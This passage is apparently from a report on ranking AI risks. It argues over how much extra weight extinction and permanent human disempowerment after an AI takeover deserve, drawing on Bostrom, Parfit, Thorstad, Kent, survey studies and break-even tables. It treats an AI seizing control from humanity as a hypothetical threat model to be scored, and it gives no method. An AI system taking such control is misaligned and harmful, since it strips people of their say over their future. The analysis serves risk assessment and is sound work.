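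The curve can also be used to score disempowerment, which a count of deaths puts at zero. Since people survive, the curve continues, but at a different height. If life without control over the future were half as good as life with it, disempowerment would lose half as much future value as extinction. If people were miserable, the curve could fall below zero, and disempowerment would be worse than extinction. Bostrom calls the kinds of existential catastrophe that people survive "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, but this depends on how bad one expects the resulting lives to be.

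AI systems would still exist after an AI takeover, so anyone who counts future lives when ranking risks has to decide what an AI civilization would be worth. That question doesn't arise when a pathogen kills everyone. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, because he sees no reason to equate a biological species with what we have reason to value. If the AI systems had worthwhile lives, the total value of the future might not fall. But he warns that another intelligent species that evolved to replace us might lack the qualities we have reason to value, and the same warning applies to AI.

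### Which premises the critics reject

Bostrom openly states the moral assumptions behind his calculation and doesn't try to prove them. Combined with his factual assumptions, they give the lost-future argument five premises:

1. If humanity avoids the catastrophe, very many people will live in the future.
2. Their lives will be good on the whole.
3. Other things being equal, the world is better if more people live good lives.
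4. A good life has the same value whenever someone lives it.
5. The value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.

Thorstad, the critic of the power-seeking argument, has also questioned the first premise. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century at 1 in 6. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries. People who think the present risk is very high therefore have to explain why it will fall. Ord expects it to fall once humanity learns to manage its new technologies, but that is an additional forecast, which a ranker can doubt while accepting all his moral views.

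There are several arguments against the second premise. The philosopher Handfield argues that any impartial reasons for prolonging the human species will probably reverse in time and favour ending it. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture cites an argument by O'Brien that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, and that vertebrates with feelings may outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one. On that view, total welfare on Earth may already be negative. But human extinction might not improve matters, because future humans may be able to reduce the animals' suffering.

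Anyone who applies an economist's discount rate to lives rejects the fourth premise. Leigh accepts rates of 3% to 5% for comparing income or consumption over time, but not for comparing lives. He notes that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

The fifth premise is harder to give up than it seems. According to Parfit, most of us believe that additional good lives have value only up to some limit in any one period. But few would accept a limit on how bad additional suffering can be, and if only the good has a limit, the suffering outweighs it in a large enough population, even if just one person in ten billion suffers. Removing the limit leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.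 He admitted that he had found no theory that avoids both problems. Even if there were a limit within each period, it would reduce the value of a crowded future much more than that of a long one, so it wouldn't defeat the argument from humanity's remaining time.

### Whether people who never live lose anything

Philosophers dispute the third premise most. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is terrible for the 8.2 billion people alive now, but the trillions who might have followed lose nothing, because they never exist. This fits how most people think about having children. If a couple decide against having a child, few would say this was bad for the child, however happy it would have been. If the same reasoning applies to whole generations, the existential weight M stays close to 1. Weaker versions of the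 view give possible people some weight, but less than people who will exist anyway.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that only the last two are admissible, because people who never exist cannot reject a principle and the end of civilization doesn't by itself give any particular person a complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to her assumption that never existing cannot harm a possible person.

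A ranker can also accept everything Finneron-Burns says about wrongness without settling how severe an outcome is, because she is concerned with whom an act would wrong, while a severity score measures how bad an outcome would be. The non-identity problem gives a reason to think that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody.

Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* begins with a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the waste leaks and kills or injures thousands. We can assume that these people would have been born even if the technician had checked the tank, so the leak makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A person-affecting view can easily explain why this is bad.

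Large policies are different, because they change who is born. A new energy system changes where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, and after enough generations nobody alive would have existed without it. Suppose a risky energy policy causes a catastrophe in the distant future. If the victims' lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them, because without it they would never have lived. Parfit thought there must be an objection to choosing such a policy, but not the ordinary one that it harms people. McMahan raises the same problem for climate change, which could bring hunger, disease and early death to billions of people 100 years from now. He says no sane person doubts that we have moral reasons not to cause this.

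The same difficulty arises when scoring permanent disempowerment on a person-affecting view. If AI systems took control in 2040, almost everyone born in 2200 would owe their existence to the events that followed. As long as their lives were worth living, their having no say over their own future would not be bad on a strict person-affecting view. The loss would count only for people alive at the takeover and any others who would have been born anyway. A permanent loss of control would then score barely worse than one that lasted a single lifetime, which is hard to believe.

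The non-identity problem suggests that worse lives make a worse future even if different people live them, but this doesn't establish the third premise. Someone can accept it and still deny that a future is better for having more people in it. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) discusses this position as the "Intuition of Neutrality", the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse.

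Neutrality has a problem that John Broome called greediness. Adding a very happy person is better than adding a moderately happy one, so the two additions can't both leave the world exactly as good as it was. "Neutral" has to mean something looser, for example that the worlds with and without the extra person are not comparable. But then a neutral change combined with a harm can also count as neutral. If the absence of trillions of people is neutral in this sense, that absence together with 8.2 billion deaths might be neutral too, although the deaths are plainly bad. Defenders of neutrality have to prevent this result, and defenders of the third premise have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion or find a way to avoid it. Neither side's argument is strong enough to justify a ranker in giving the other side no weight.

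As Gowers's calculation showed, rejecting the third premise wouldn't make extinction a low priority. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture describes a model by the economist Charles Jones, which values lives by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If someone would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a statistical life is $10 million. Some versions of the model justify spending 1% of GDP every year on reducing existential risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. The main version with purely selfish preferences justifies spending more than 8%. These results support a large budget for preventing extinction, but not a weight above 1.

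### Projects that need successors

Living people may also lose something if nobody will come after them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be dismayed and that many of their activities would seem pointless. A cancer researcher whose work might produce a treatment in fifty years would have much less reason to continue, and so would someone trying to keep a musical tradition alive. Scheffler thinks the reaction would be much the same if people became infertile and nobody died early.

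*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) draws a related distinction between individual death and extinction in an economic model. People who aren't purely selfish can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but they can't offset the risk of extinction this way. Handfield also holds that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations.

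These reasons don't depend on possible people having claims, so a person-affecting view can accept at least some of them. But they probably justify a much smaller weight than Sagan's or Bostrom's numbers would. The cancer researcher needs successors for a century or two, and another billion years would add little to the point of the research. The reasons also apply to some disasters that aren't existential. A flood or massacre that kills every speaker of a language ends their tradition just as completely, so a ranker who counts the loss of traditions should give some extra weight to such disasters too.

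Disempowerment would ruin some projects and leave others intact. People under AI rule might go on raising children, singing and practising their religion. They could not continue a campaign for democratic reform, because nothing they decided would change how they were governed. Scientists might find that AI systems had already answered their questions. The loss of such projects is therefore a reason to give permanent disempowerment some weight, but how much depends on which activities would still be worthwhile.

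### The value of humanity itself

Frick gives another reason for humanity to continue, which is that it has what he calls final value, meaning value for its own sake. He contrasts responding to this value with trying to maximise the number of happy lives. Someone who values a species of whale in this way wants it to survive, but doesn't need there to be as many whales as possible. Likewise, someone can think humanity's survival is very important without thinking that 20 billion people would be better than 10 billion.

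This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, doesn't require the third premise, and makes the extra weight independent of how many people might live in the future. But it gives a ranker no way to convert humanity's final value into a number of deaths. The intuition that losing humanity would be terrible is as consistent with a weight of 2 as with a weight of 2,000. Finneron-Burns would give this value no weight in judging whether causing extinction is wrong, since she rejects the loss of rational life and civilization as a reason.

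Whether Frick's reason extends to permanent disempowerment depends on what has to survive. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper about the term, points out that Frick asks what the survival of humanity means but doesn't give a positive answer. It suggests that most people, when pressed, think of humanity more as an entity independent of its members than as just all living humans. If that entity is a species, it survives comfortable disempowerment, but permanent disempowerment might destroy a civilization that shapes its own laws, arts and aims, even with billions of people still alive. Valuing the civilization seems closer to why people would object to losing control, but the appeal to final value doesn't by itself establish that reading.

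### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Economists usually study disasters that end. In his Australian Treasury lecture, given on 21 May 2026, Leigh said that recessions, wars and floods all allow recovery, and that extinction belongs to "a different class of risk". He expressed the difference with a standard formula for the welfare of a society over time:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here u(cₜ) is the wellbeing people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future, and E is the average over possible futures. Sₜ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In an ordinary disaster, consumption falls and later recovers. In extinction, Sₜ drops to 0 and stays there, so society loses all the wellbeing it would have had in later years.

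Leigh said he wasn't advocating a single policy, and he proposed no number for the extra weight. But his lecture is useful evidence that a serving minister can defend the distinction in terms treasuries already use, so a regulator who gives existential outcomes their own category would not have to rely only on philosophers.

Every death is permanent, so permanence alone does not justify giving extinction extra weight. But extinction also removes the chance to learn. After a severe pandemic, governments could tighten laboratory rules and build up vaccine stocks, which would make the next one less likely or less deadly. Nobody would be left to correct the failures that led to extinction. Evaluators therefore have a reason to look for those failures in advance, even if they weight the outcome only by its death toll.

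Even people who are unsure about the lost-future argument have a reason to give existential outcomes extra weight. If humanity survives, later generations can work out whether Parfit or his critics were right. If they agreed with Handfield that the species should end, they could still act on that, but nobody can undo an extinction that turns out to have been a terrible loss. Leigh similarly describes Ord's argument as being about the option value of survival, which is the value of keeping a choice open.

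This reason applies to permanent disempowerment at least as well as to extinction. Leigh allowed that a survivable catastrophe could belong in the same category as extinction if it permanently prevented recovery. His formula still does not capture disempowerment, because Sₜ stays at 1 and people might consume more than before. But disempowered people have lost the ability to change the arrangement they live under, and that ability is what gives an option its value. By the same reasoning, survival is worth less as an option if later generations are not free to choose or would choose badly, and a population trapped in permanent misery might be worse than no population.

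### What people judge when asked

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. They then asked participants who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. They classed those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

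Other participants saw a changed version. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The study included 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

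| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about most people's first answer. The researchers conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long term. The results for the reminder and the very good future support this in both countries. The sterility result is weaker evidence, because the increase in the US sample was not statistically significant.

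The original question can't measure how much weight people would put on the future. The 80% catastrophe kills 80% of the population, and extinction also kills the other 20% and eliminates the future. Someone who expects full recovery from the catastrophe should find extinction uniquely bad if they think losing the future is worse than the deaths of 60% of the population. That is true for any M above 1.6, so a person with M = 2 and a person with M = 1 million would give the same answer.

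A "no" is also ambiguous, because the original version didn't mention recovery. If a participant thought the survivors had only a 30% chance of rebuilding, most of the expected loss of the future would come with the 80% catastrophe, so they should choose the earlier difference however much they cared about the future. The reminder said recovery was possible, and the version with the very good future said it would happen. Part of the increase may therefore come from removing this doubt rather than from drawing attention to later generations.

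The US and Oxford samples were the researchers' own replications, and no later team appears to have repeated the three-outcome test. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examined related questions in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of participants in three surveys thought extinction within about a century would be bad. The reasons US participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first two go beyond the deaths, so people do seem to recognise such losses when they see them on a list.

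Survey participants gave preventing extinction limited priority. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30% for preventing it to become society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. The median estimates of the actual chance were 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants.

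Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to everyone in a city of one million, which was meant to make the much larger stakes of extinction clearer. The median probability of extinction they required before making its prevention the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%, but how they wanted to divide resources between preventing extinction and addressing ordinary social problems hardly changed. In another experiment, a short course on multiplying probability by harm didn't change that division either. The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and may not follow from their stated beliefs about likelihood and harm. A regulator who based M on public opinion would therefore get different answers from people's stated thresholds than from how they divide resources.

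## How much more it should count

The reasons for giving existential outcomes extra weight don't supply a number, but a ranking needs one. An existential outcome counts as M times the deaths of everyone now alive, so a domain with a probability q of extinction scores q × M × 8.2 billion. It ranks above a bounded domain when

q × M × 8.2 billion > D

where D is the bounded domain's expected deaths. The break-even probability is therefore D ÷ (M × 8.2 billion), and doubling M halves it.

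### When the weight changes the order

The weight changes the ranking only if q is between D ÷ (M × 8.2 billion) and D ÷ 8.2 billion. Loss of control ranks first on deaths alone if q is above that band, and second even with the weight if q is below it. With M = 10, the band runs from 0.01% to 0.1% when loss of control is compared with the worked example's pandemic, and from 1 in 82 million to 1 in 8.2 million when it is compared with the chemical or radiological attack. A larger M lowers the bottom of each band but doesn't change the top.

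Most published forecasts are far above the top of the attack's band. Even the superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put q at about 0.001% per decade, some 80 times the top of the band. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates from well-known figures in AI, mostly for this century. They range from over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, to under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If LeCun's figure were exactly 0.01% by 2100, it would be about 0.0013% per decade, still a hundred times the top of the band. He may mean a much lower figure, and if q is zero, no value of M can raise the score. But anyone who accepts one of the other estimates should rank loss of control above the attack even without extra weight.

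The pandemic is a closer comparison. The table shows several forecasts as rough ten-year figures and gives the weight that would rank loss of control first.

| Forecast for AI | Ten-year q | M needed to outrank the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters who best predicted others' answers | 0.001% | more than 100 |
| All superforecasters, median | 0.015% | more than 6.7 |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | 0.4% | none |
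| Tournament experts, median | 0.54% | none |
| Ord, for any existential catastrophe | 1% | none |

According to Growiec and Prettner, users of the online forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Growiec and Prettner also pass on a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because nobody would be left to lose points for wrongly predicting survival. For this comparison, readers need to decide whether M is above or below about 7 only if they trust the superforecasters rather than one of the three higher forecasts.

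### Weights from counting future lives

If every future life counts as much as a present one, M is easy to calculate. Extinction costs the 8.2 billion lives of people now alive plus F future lives that would otherwise have followed, so

M = 1 + F ÷ 8.2 billion.

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives give an M of about 1.2 million, and Sagan's 500 trillion give about 61,000. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists several later estimates. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people at a time for another 500 million years, which makes M about 6 million. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is based on the same population for only a million years, which lowers M to about 12,000. They estimate 10³⁶ lives if humanity settles the Milky Way, which would make M about 10²⁶.

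These weights treat the death of a living person as the loss of a whole life. If living people have 40 years left on average and future people live for 100, counting years instead of lives makes the weights about two and a half times as large. That hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of 10²². They all rest on the same moral assumption, and nearly all the variation comes from guesses about how long humanity will last and where it will live.

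### Kent's bound on an acceptable risk

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) applies a weight of this kind to an actual safety decision. He examines physicists' assurances about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Theory gave convincing reasons to think this couldn't happen. Two groups of physicists also used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which the group called safe.

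Kent multiplied that limit by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He thought the authorities would clearly not have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent acknowledged that 120 was an upper limit and that the true risk might be zero, but he argued that an upper limit reassures people only if they would accept a risk that high.

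He then asked what limit would be consistent with existing safety policy. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the operators of nuclear waste sites to go on reducing risks until serious harm was less likely than 1 in a million per year. Kent took five deaths as typical of the accidents concerned. The calculation runs as follows:

- 5 deaths × 10⁻⁶ per year = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year;
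- dividing by 6 billion people gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for killing everyone;
- 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, each living 100 years, makes 10¹⁷ future lives, or 10⁷ times the present population in round figures;
- dividing the limit by 10⁷ gives 10⁻²² per year.

The factor of 10⁷ in the last step is an existential weight, though Kent doesn't use the term. He calls the step controversial and asks who the loss of future lives would be bad for. He answers that it would be bad both for the people who never live and for us, who would have no successors, but he concedes that both ideas raise difficulties. He also says policy should follow the majority's view on whether killing everyone is far worse than killing almost everyone.

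Kent's main criticism doesn't depend on this step. A limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, two million times looser than the limit he derived from present lives alone. The collider's empirical limits already failed that stricter standard at M = 1, so a weight of ten million didn't change the conclusion. Likewise, the extra weight doesn't change the result of the comparison between loss of control and the chemical attack.

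He also gives a reason for extra weight that doesn't depend on future people. Standard risk analysis assumes that societies are risk-averse and that a single event that kills N people is at least N times as bad as one death. A ranker who accepts this should give extinction more weight than its expected deaths alone would justify. But the same applies to the pandemic, which also kills a very large number of people at once, so only the difference between the two weights would affect their order.

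### Discounting later years

Economists usually give later years less weight than earlier ones. Suppose the population stays constant at N people, everyone alive has 40 years left, and each year of life counts for δ less than the year before. If humanity would otherwise continue indefinitely, extinction loses N ÷ δ discounted life-years. The people now alive would have lived N × (1 − e^(−40δ)) ÷ δ of these. Dividing the first amount by the second gives

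M = 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−40δ)).

At a discount rate of 1% a year, the weight M is about 3, and at 0.1% it is about 26. Growiec and Prettner use rates from 0.2% to 5% in their economic model of AI risk, which would give weights of about 13 and 1.2 under this formula. They note that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value. M would then be infinite too.

The choice of discount rate is partly moral. Leigh objects that discounting lives makes a person in one century worth more than billions in another, and this objection applies to any rate above zero over a long enough period. But *The Paradox of Doom* points out that the risk of human extinction is a reason to discount the future, just as people who may not survive prefer to consume early. This reason doesn't treat later people as less important, so someone who thinks every life matters equally can still multiply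 the value of each future year by the probability that humanity will be alive then.

On that interpretation, a rate of 0.1% a year means about a 10% chance of extinction per century, which some people believe, while a rate of 1% means a 63% chance, which very few do. So a ranker who gets M = 3 from a 1% rate is almost certainly also discounting lives because they come later, and has to defend doing so.

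A small M doesn't make a large risk acceptable either. At a discount rate of 3%, M is about 1.4. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a planner with that rate should accept in return for economic growth of 30% a year. They think most evidence suggests that extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, and in that case the planner should accept a risk of about 0.28%. If it loses value more slowly, the figure rises to 45%. Their result depends much more on this assumption than on how much the planner discounts the future.

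### Thorstad's criticisms

The million-fold weights are based on the assumption that if humanity avoids one catastrophe, it will live out the whole future. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that all future lives count equally, but argues that the assumption about survival is badly wrong.

Bostrom's reduction of one-millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100 million lives only if it applies to the total risk over the next billion years. That is ten million centuries, and Thorstad calculates that even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving them all requires the risk in each century to be below about two in a million. Many of the people who worry most about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Such a small reduction in the total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and people alive today have little influence over most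 of those centuries.

His second criticism is that estimates for one danger ignore all the others. *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, uses a simple model in which the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If that risk is r, and humanity survives the present century, the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

The expected number of further centuries is 4 if r, the risk per century, is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%. If each century adds one population the size of today's, M is one more than that number, which equals 1 ÷ r. M is therefore 5 when r is 20% and 1,000 when r is 0.1%. On this model, people who are very pessimistic about humanity's chances should give extinction a much smaller weight than optimists do.

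The model also has the odd consequence that halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Going from 20% to 10% removes ten percentage points of risk to a future worth five populations' lives, while going from 2% to 1% removes one point of risk to a future worth fifty. Either reduction is worth half of one population's lives.

The same cancellation can affect a ranking of AI risks. Suppose loss of control is the only existential risk and is equally likely in every decade. If q is 1% per decade, r is about 10% per century and M is about 10. If q is 0.01%, r is about 0.1% and M is about 1,000. In both cases, q times M is about 10%, and loss of control scores about a hundred times as much as the pandemic. A ranker who becomes more worried about AI and expects the danger to last has to raise q and lower M together. But if other dangers add 20% per century,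 M is only about 5, and a q of 0.01% gives 4.1 million weighted deaths, half the pandemic's score.

Thorstad shows how much this can matter with a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its level. One of their methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises further, to $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is $100.

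He considers ways to restore the high value. Later centuries might be better than this one because more people will be alive or their lives will improve. If each century is worth one present century more than the last, M at a 20% risk rises from 5 to 21, and if value grows with the square of time, it rises to about 180. Settling other stars would help more, but it also depends on low risk. In Tarsney's model, which assumes humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, spending on humanity's survival beats spending on global health only if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If each colony grows for a thousand years before it sends out settlers, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15%.

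### If the danger passes

The main reply to Thorstad is Ord's, which Sagan also gave: the present is unusually dangerous, and the risk may fall to a very low level once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. *High risk, low reward* gives a formula for this case. With n more centuries at a high risk r, followed by a permanently low risk s, the expected number of further centuries is

(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) × (1 − r) ÷ r + (1 − r)ⁿ × (1 − s) ÷ s.

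Suppose existential risk is 20% in this century and in each of the next two, then falls to 0.01% per century. Humanity has a 64% chance of surviving the two later centuries and can then expect about 10,000 more, so M is about 6,400. If the risk instead stays at 20% for twenty centuries after this one, the chance of surviving them is about 1%, and M is only about 120. M can therefore be high even if the risk is high now, but only if the risk soon falls very far.

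Growiec and Prettner describe economic models in which growth raises existential risk at first, and people then spend more of their growing wealth on safety until the risk falls again. According to a comment on the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one such model depends on safety research reducing risk exponentially, and quickly enough. Thorstad doubts that there is much support for a permanent fall of this size. Every later generation would have to keep the risk low, although each bears only a small part of the loss from extinction and none can make the next do the same.

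Neither side has evidence about conditions thousands of years from now. Assuming that the risk will stay at exactly 20% forever is as bold as assuming that it will fall to almost nothing. Even a modest probability that it will fall that far raises the average M a great deal. If a ranker thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger passes, as in the example with two more centuries, and a 90% chance that it never does, the average is about 640.

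### How many people will be born

Thorstad's third criticism is that the large estimates are based on how many people the Earth could support rather than how many there will be. Women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, compared with more than 5 in 1965, and a rate below about 2 eventually shrinks the population. Geruso and Spears projected that if the rate settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing else threatened humanity. That gives a weight between about 3.4 and 4.7.

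A projection that holds birth rates steady for many centuries is very uncertain, because groups with many children could become a larger share of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest, and that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons not to count on birth rates recovering, but they don't rule out a recovery over a thousand years.

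If the projection is right, it also changes the pandemic's score. A shrinking population wouldn't necessarily make up its losses, so killing a tenth of humanity could also prevent about a tenth of all later births. The pandemic would then deserve the same weight as extinction, and the weight would cancel out of the comparison. Thorstad cites Alexandrie and Eden, who find that wars and famines in the coming decades may reduce the number of future lives by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would. Applying M only to existential outcomes assumes that the population recovers from every other catastrophe.

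### The weights compared

The table shows the main results. The last column gives the probability of extinction above which loss of control outranks the pandemic. The superforecasters' median is about 1 in 6,700.

| Assumption | M | Break-even probability against the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | about 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Life-years discounted at 1% a year | 3 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 20 to 30 billion more births | 3.4 to 4.7 | 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 4,700 |
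| Constant extinction risk of 20% per century | 5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Life-years discounted at 0.1% a year | 26 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Constant extinction risk of 0.1% per century | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two more centuries at 20%, then 0.01% | 6,400 | 1 in 6.4 million |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives | 1.2 million | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives | 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

With the superforecasters' median, the pandemic stays first under the first four assumptions and loss of control ranks first under the rest. The difference between 26 and 10 million, which much of the philosophical argument is about, affects this comparison only if q is below 1 in 26,000.

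### Theories that don't add up lives

All the weights so far assume that the value of the future is a sum over people or years. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, examine theories in which it is not a sum. Under average utilitarianism, for instance, a world is better if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher.

Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 50 on some scale. Adding 10 billion people at 60 raises the average to about 50.9. Adding 10¹⁶ people at 60 raises it almost to 60, and adding more at that level could never raise it past 60. A million times as many new people therefore add only about 11 times as much value. If the new people were at 50 instead, they would add nothing, and extinction would matter only for its effect on people now alive.

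But Tarsney and Thomas show that this resistance to large numbers weakens when many other beings exist whatever we do. They mention that quintillions of insects and other animals may be alive at any one time. Suppose the average already includes 10¹⁸ animals with a welfare of zero. Adding ten billion people with a welfare of 60 raises the average by only 0.0000006, while adding 10¹⁶ such people raises it by about 0.6, almost a million times as much. Average utilitarianism then gives nearly the same answer as adding up everyone's welfare. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether insects have welfare and on how much an insect's life should count next to a human's, so the argument doesn't support the large weights for someone who leaves insects out.

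Other theories still add up welfare across lives, but count each life as its welfare minus a critical level. If that level is 50 and future people would be at 60, each of them adds 10 instead of 60, and the part of M that comes from the future shrinks to a sixth of its size. If they would be at 40, their lives would make the world worse on these theories.

### If the future might be bad

That last possibility arises on simple addition too, if future lives might contain more suffering than happiness. Let k be the expected quality of future lives compared with present ones, so that k = 1 means equally good and a negative k means bad overall. Then

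M = 1 + k × F ÷ 8.2 billion.

A small chance of a bad future makes little difference if that future would be only as bad as a good future is good. With a 10% chance, k is 0.8, and Bostrom's weight falls from 1.2 million to about 980,000. But if the bad future would be ten times as intense, a 9% chance makes k 0.01 and M about 12,000. A 10% chance makes k −0.1 and M about −120,000, so extinction would be a good thing. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a percentage point, so for someone who takes extreme suffering seriously, even the sign of M is uncertain.

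Nobody should plan an assessment programme around a negative M. Developers and regulators answer to living people, who would all die if humanity went extinct, and they have no mandate to decide that humanity's future isn't worth having. Setting M to at least 1 is a reasonable way to respect that, but it biases the average upward if a ranker discards the large negative estimates as too speculative and keeps the large positive ones. A ranker who is that cautious about the negative estimates should also reduce the positive ones.

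### Scoring permanent disempowerment

To avoid giving disempowerment a score of zero when nobody dies, a ranker can score its two effects separately, in the same units as extinction. Let a be how bad permanent disempowerment would be for people now alive, as a fraction of how bad their deaths would be, and let b be the fraction of the future's value that it would destroy. Disempowerment then counts as

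a + b × (M − 1)

times the deaths of everyone now alive.

To estimate *a*, a ranker could ask people how many years of life they would give up to avoid permanent AI rule, as health economists do for illness. An answer of four years from someone who expects to live another 40 implies *a* = 0.1. No such survey appears to exist for disempowerment, and people may be poor judges of a condition nobody has experienced, but asking the question would at least make the ranker's assumption explicit.

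The value of b is close to zero for someone who cares only about happiness and expects comfortable lives under AI rule, 0.5 for someone who thinks half of a good future's value comes from people shaping it, and above 1 for someone who expects misery. Growiec and Prettner group permanent disempowerment with extinction and assign zero value to both, which amounts to setting a and b to 1. Thorstad likewise models every existential catastrophe as extinction, partly because, on many views, little value would remain afterwards.

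With a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and M = 26, disempowerment counts as 12.6 times everyone's deaths, about half as bad as extinction. On a person-affecting view, where M is 1, only a remains, so disempowerment counts as 0.1 times everyone's deaths, or 820 million. That is also the pandemic's toll, so disempowerment would outrank the pandemic if it were more likely than 1%. Saeri and colleagues' severity scale gives a much lower weight. It treats authoritarian lock-in as equivalent to a million deaths, which is a weight of about 0.0001, and their alternative of 100 million deaths gives about 0.01.

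The extra term can change which risk ranks first. With the superforecasters' 0.015% probability of extinction and M = 5, extinction alone gives about 6.2 million weighted deaths, fewer than the pandemic's 8.2 million. If, for illustration, permanent disempowerment without mass death has a probability of 0.03% and a and b stay the same, it counts as 2.1 times everyone's deaths. That adds about 5.2 million weighted deaths, which puts loss of control first.

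### Combining the moral views

Most rankers will be unsure which moral view is right. If they average the views' weights for existential outcomes according to how likely each view seems, the largest weight will dominate the result.

Suppose someone gives 40% credence to a person-affecting view (M = 1), 30% to discounting life-years at 1% (M = 3), and 30% to the view that all future lives count equally. The weight under the third view depends on how long humanity will last, which is uncertain. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century, which gives M = 5, and a 5% chance of Bostrom's billion-year future. The average M for this view is then about 60,000. This is an ordinary expected value, since the uncertainty is about facts, and someone who holds the view can't drop the 5% case merely because it dominates the average. Whether anyone should follow expected value when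 the stakes are this lopsided is the problem of fanaticism.

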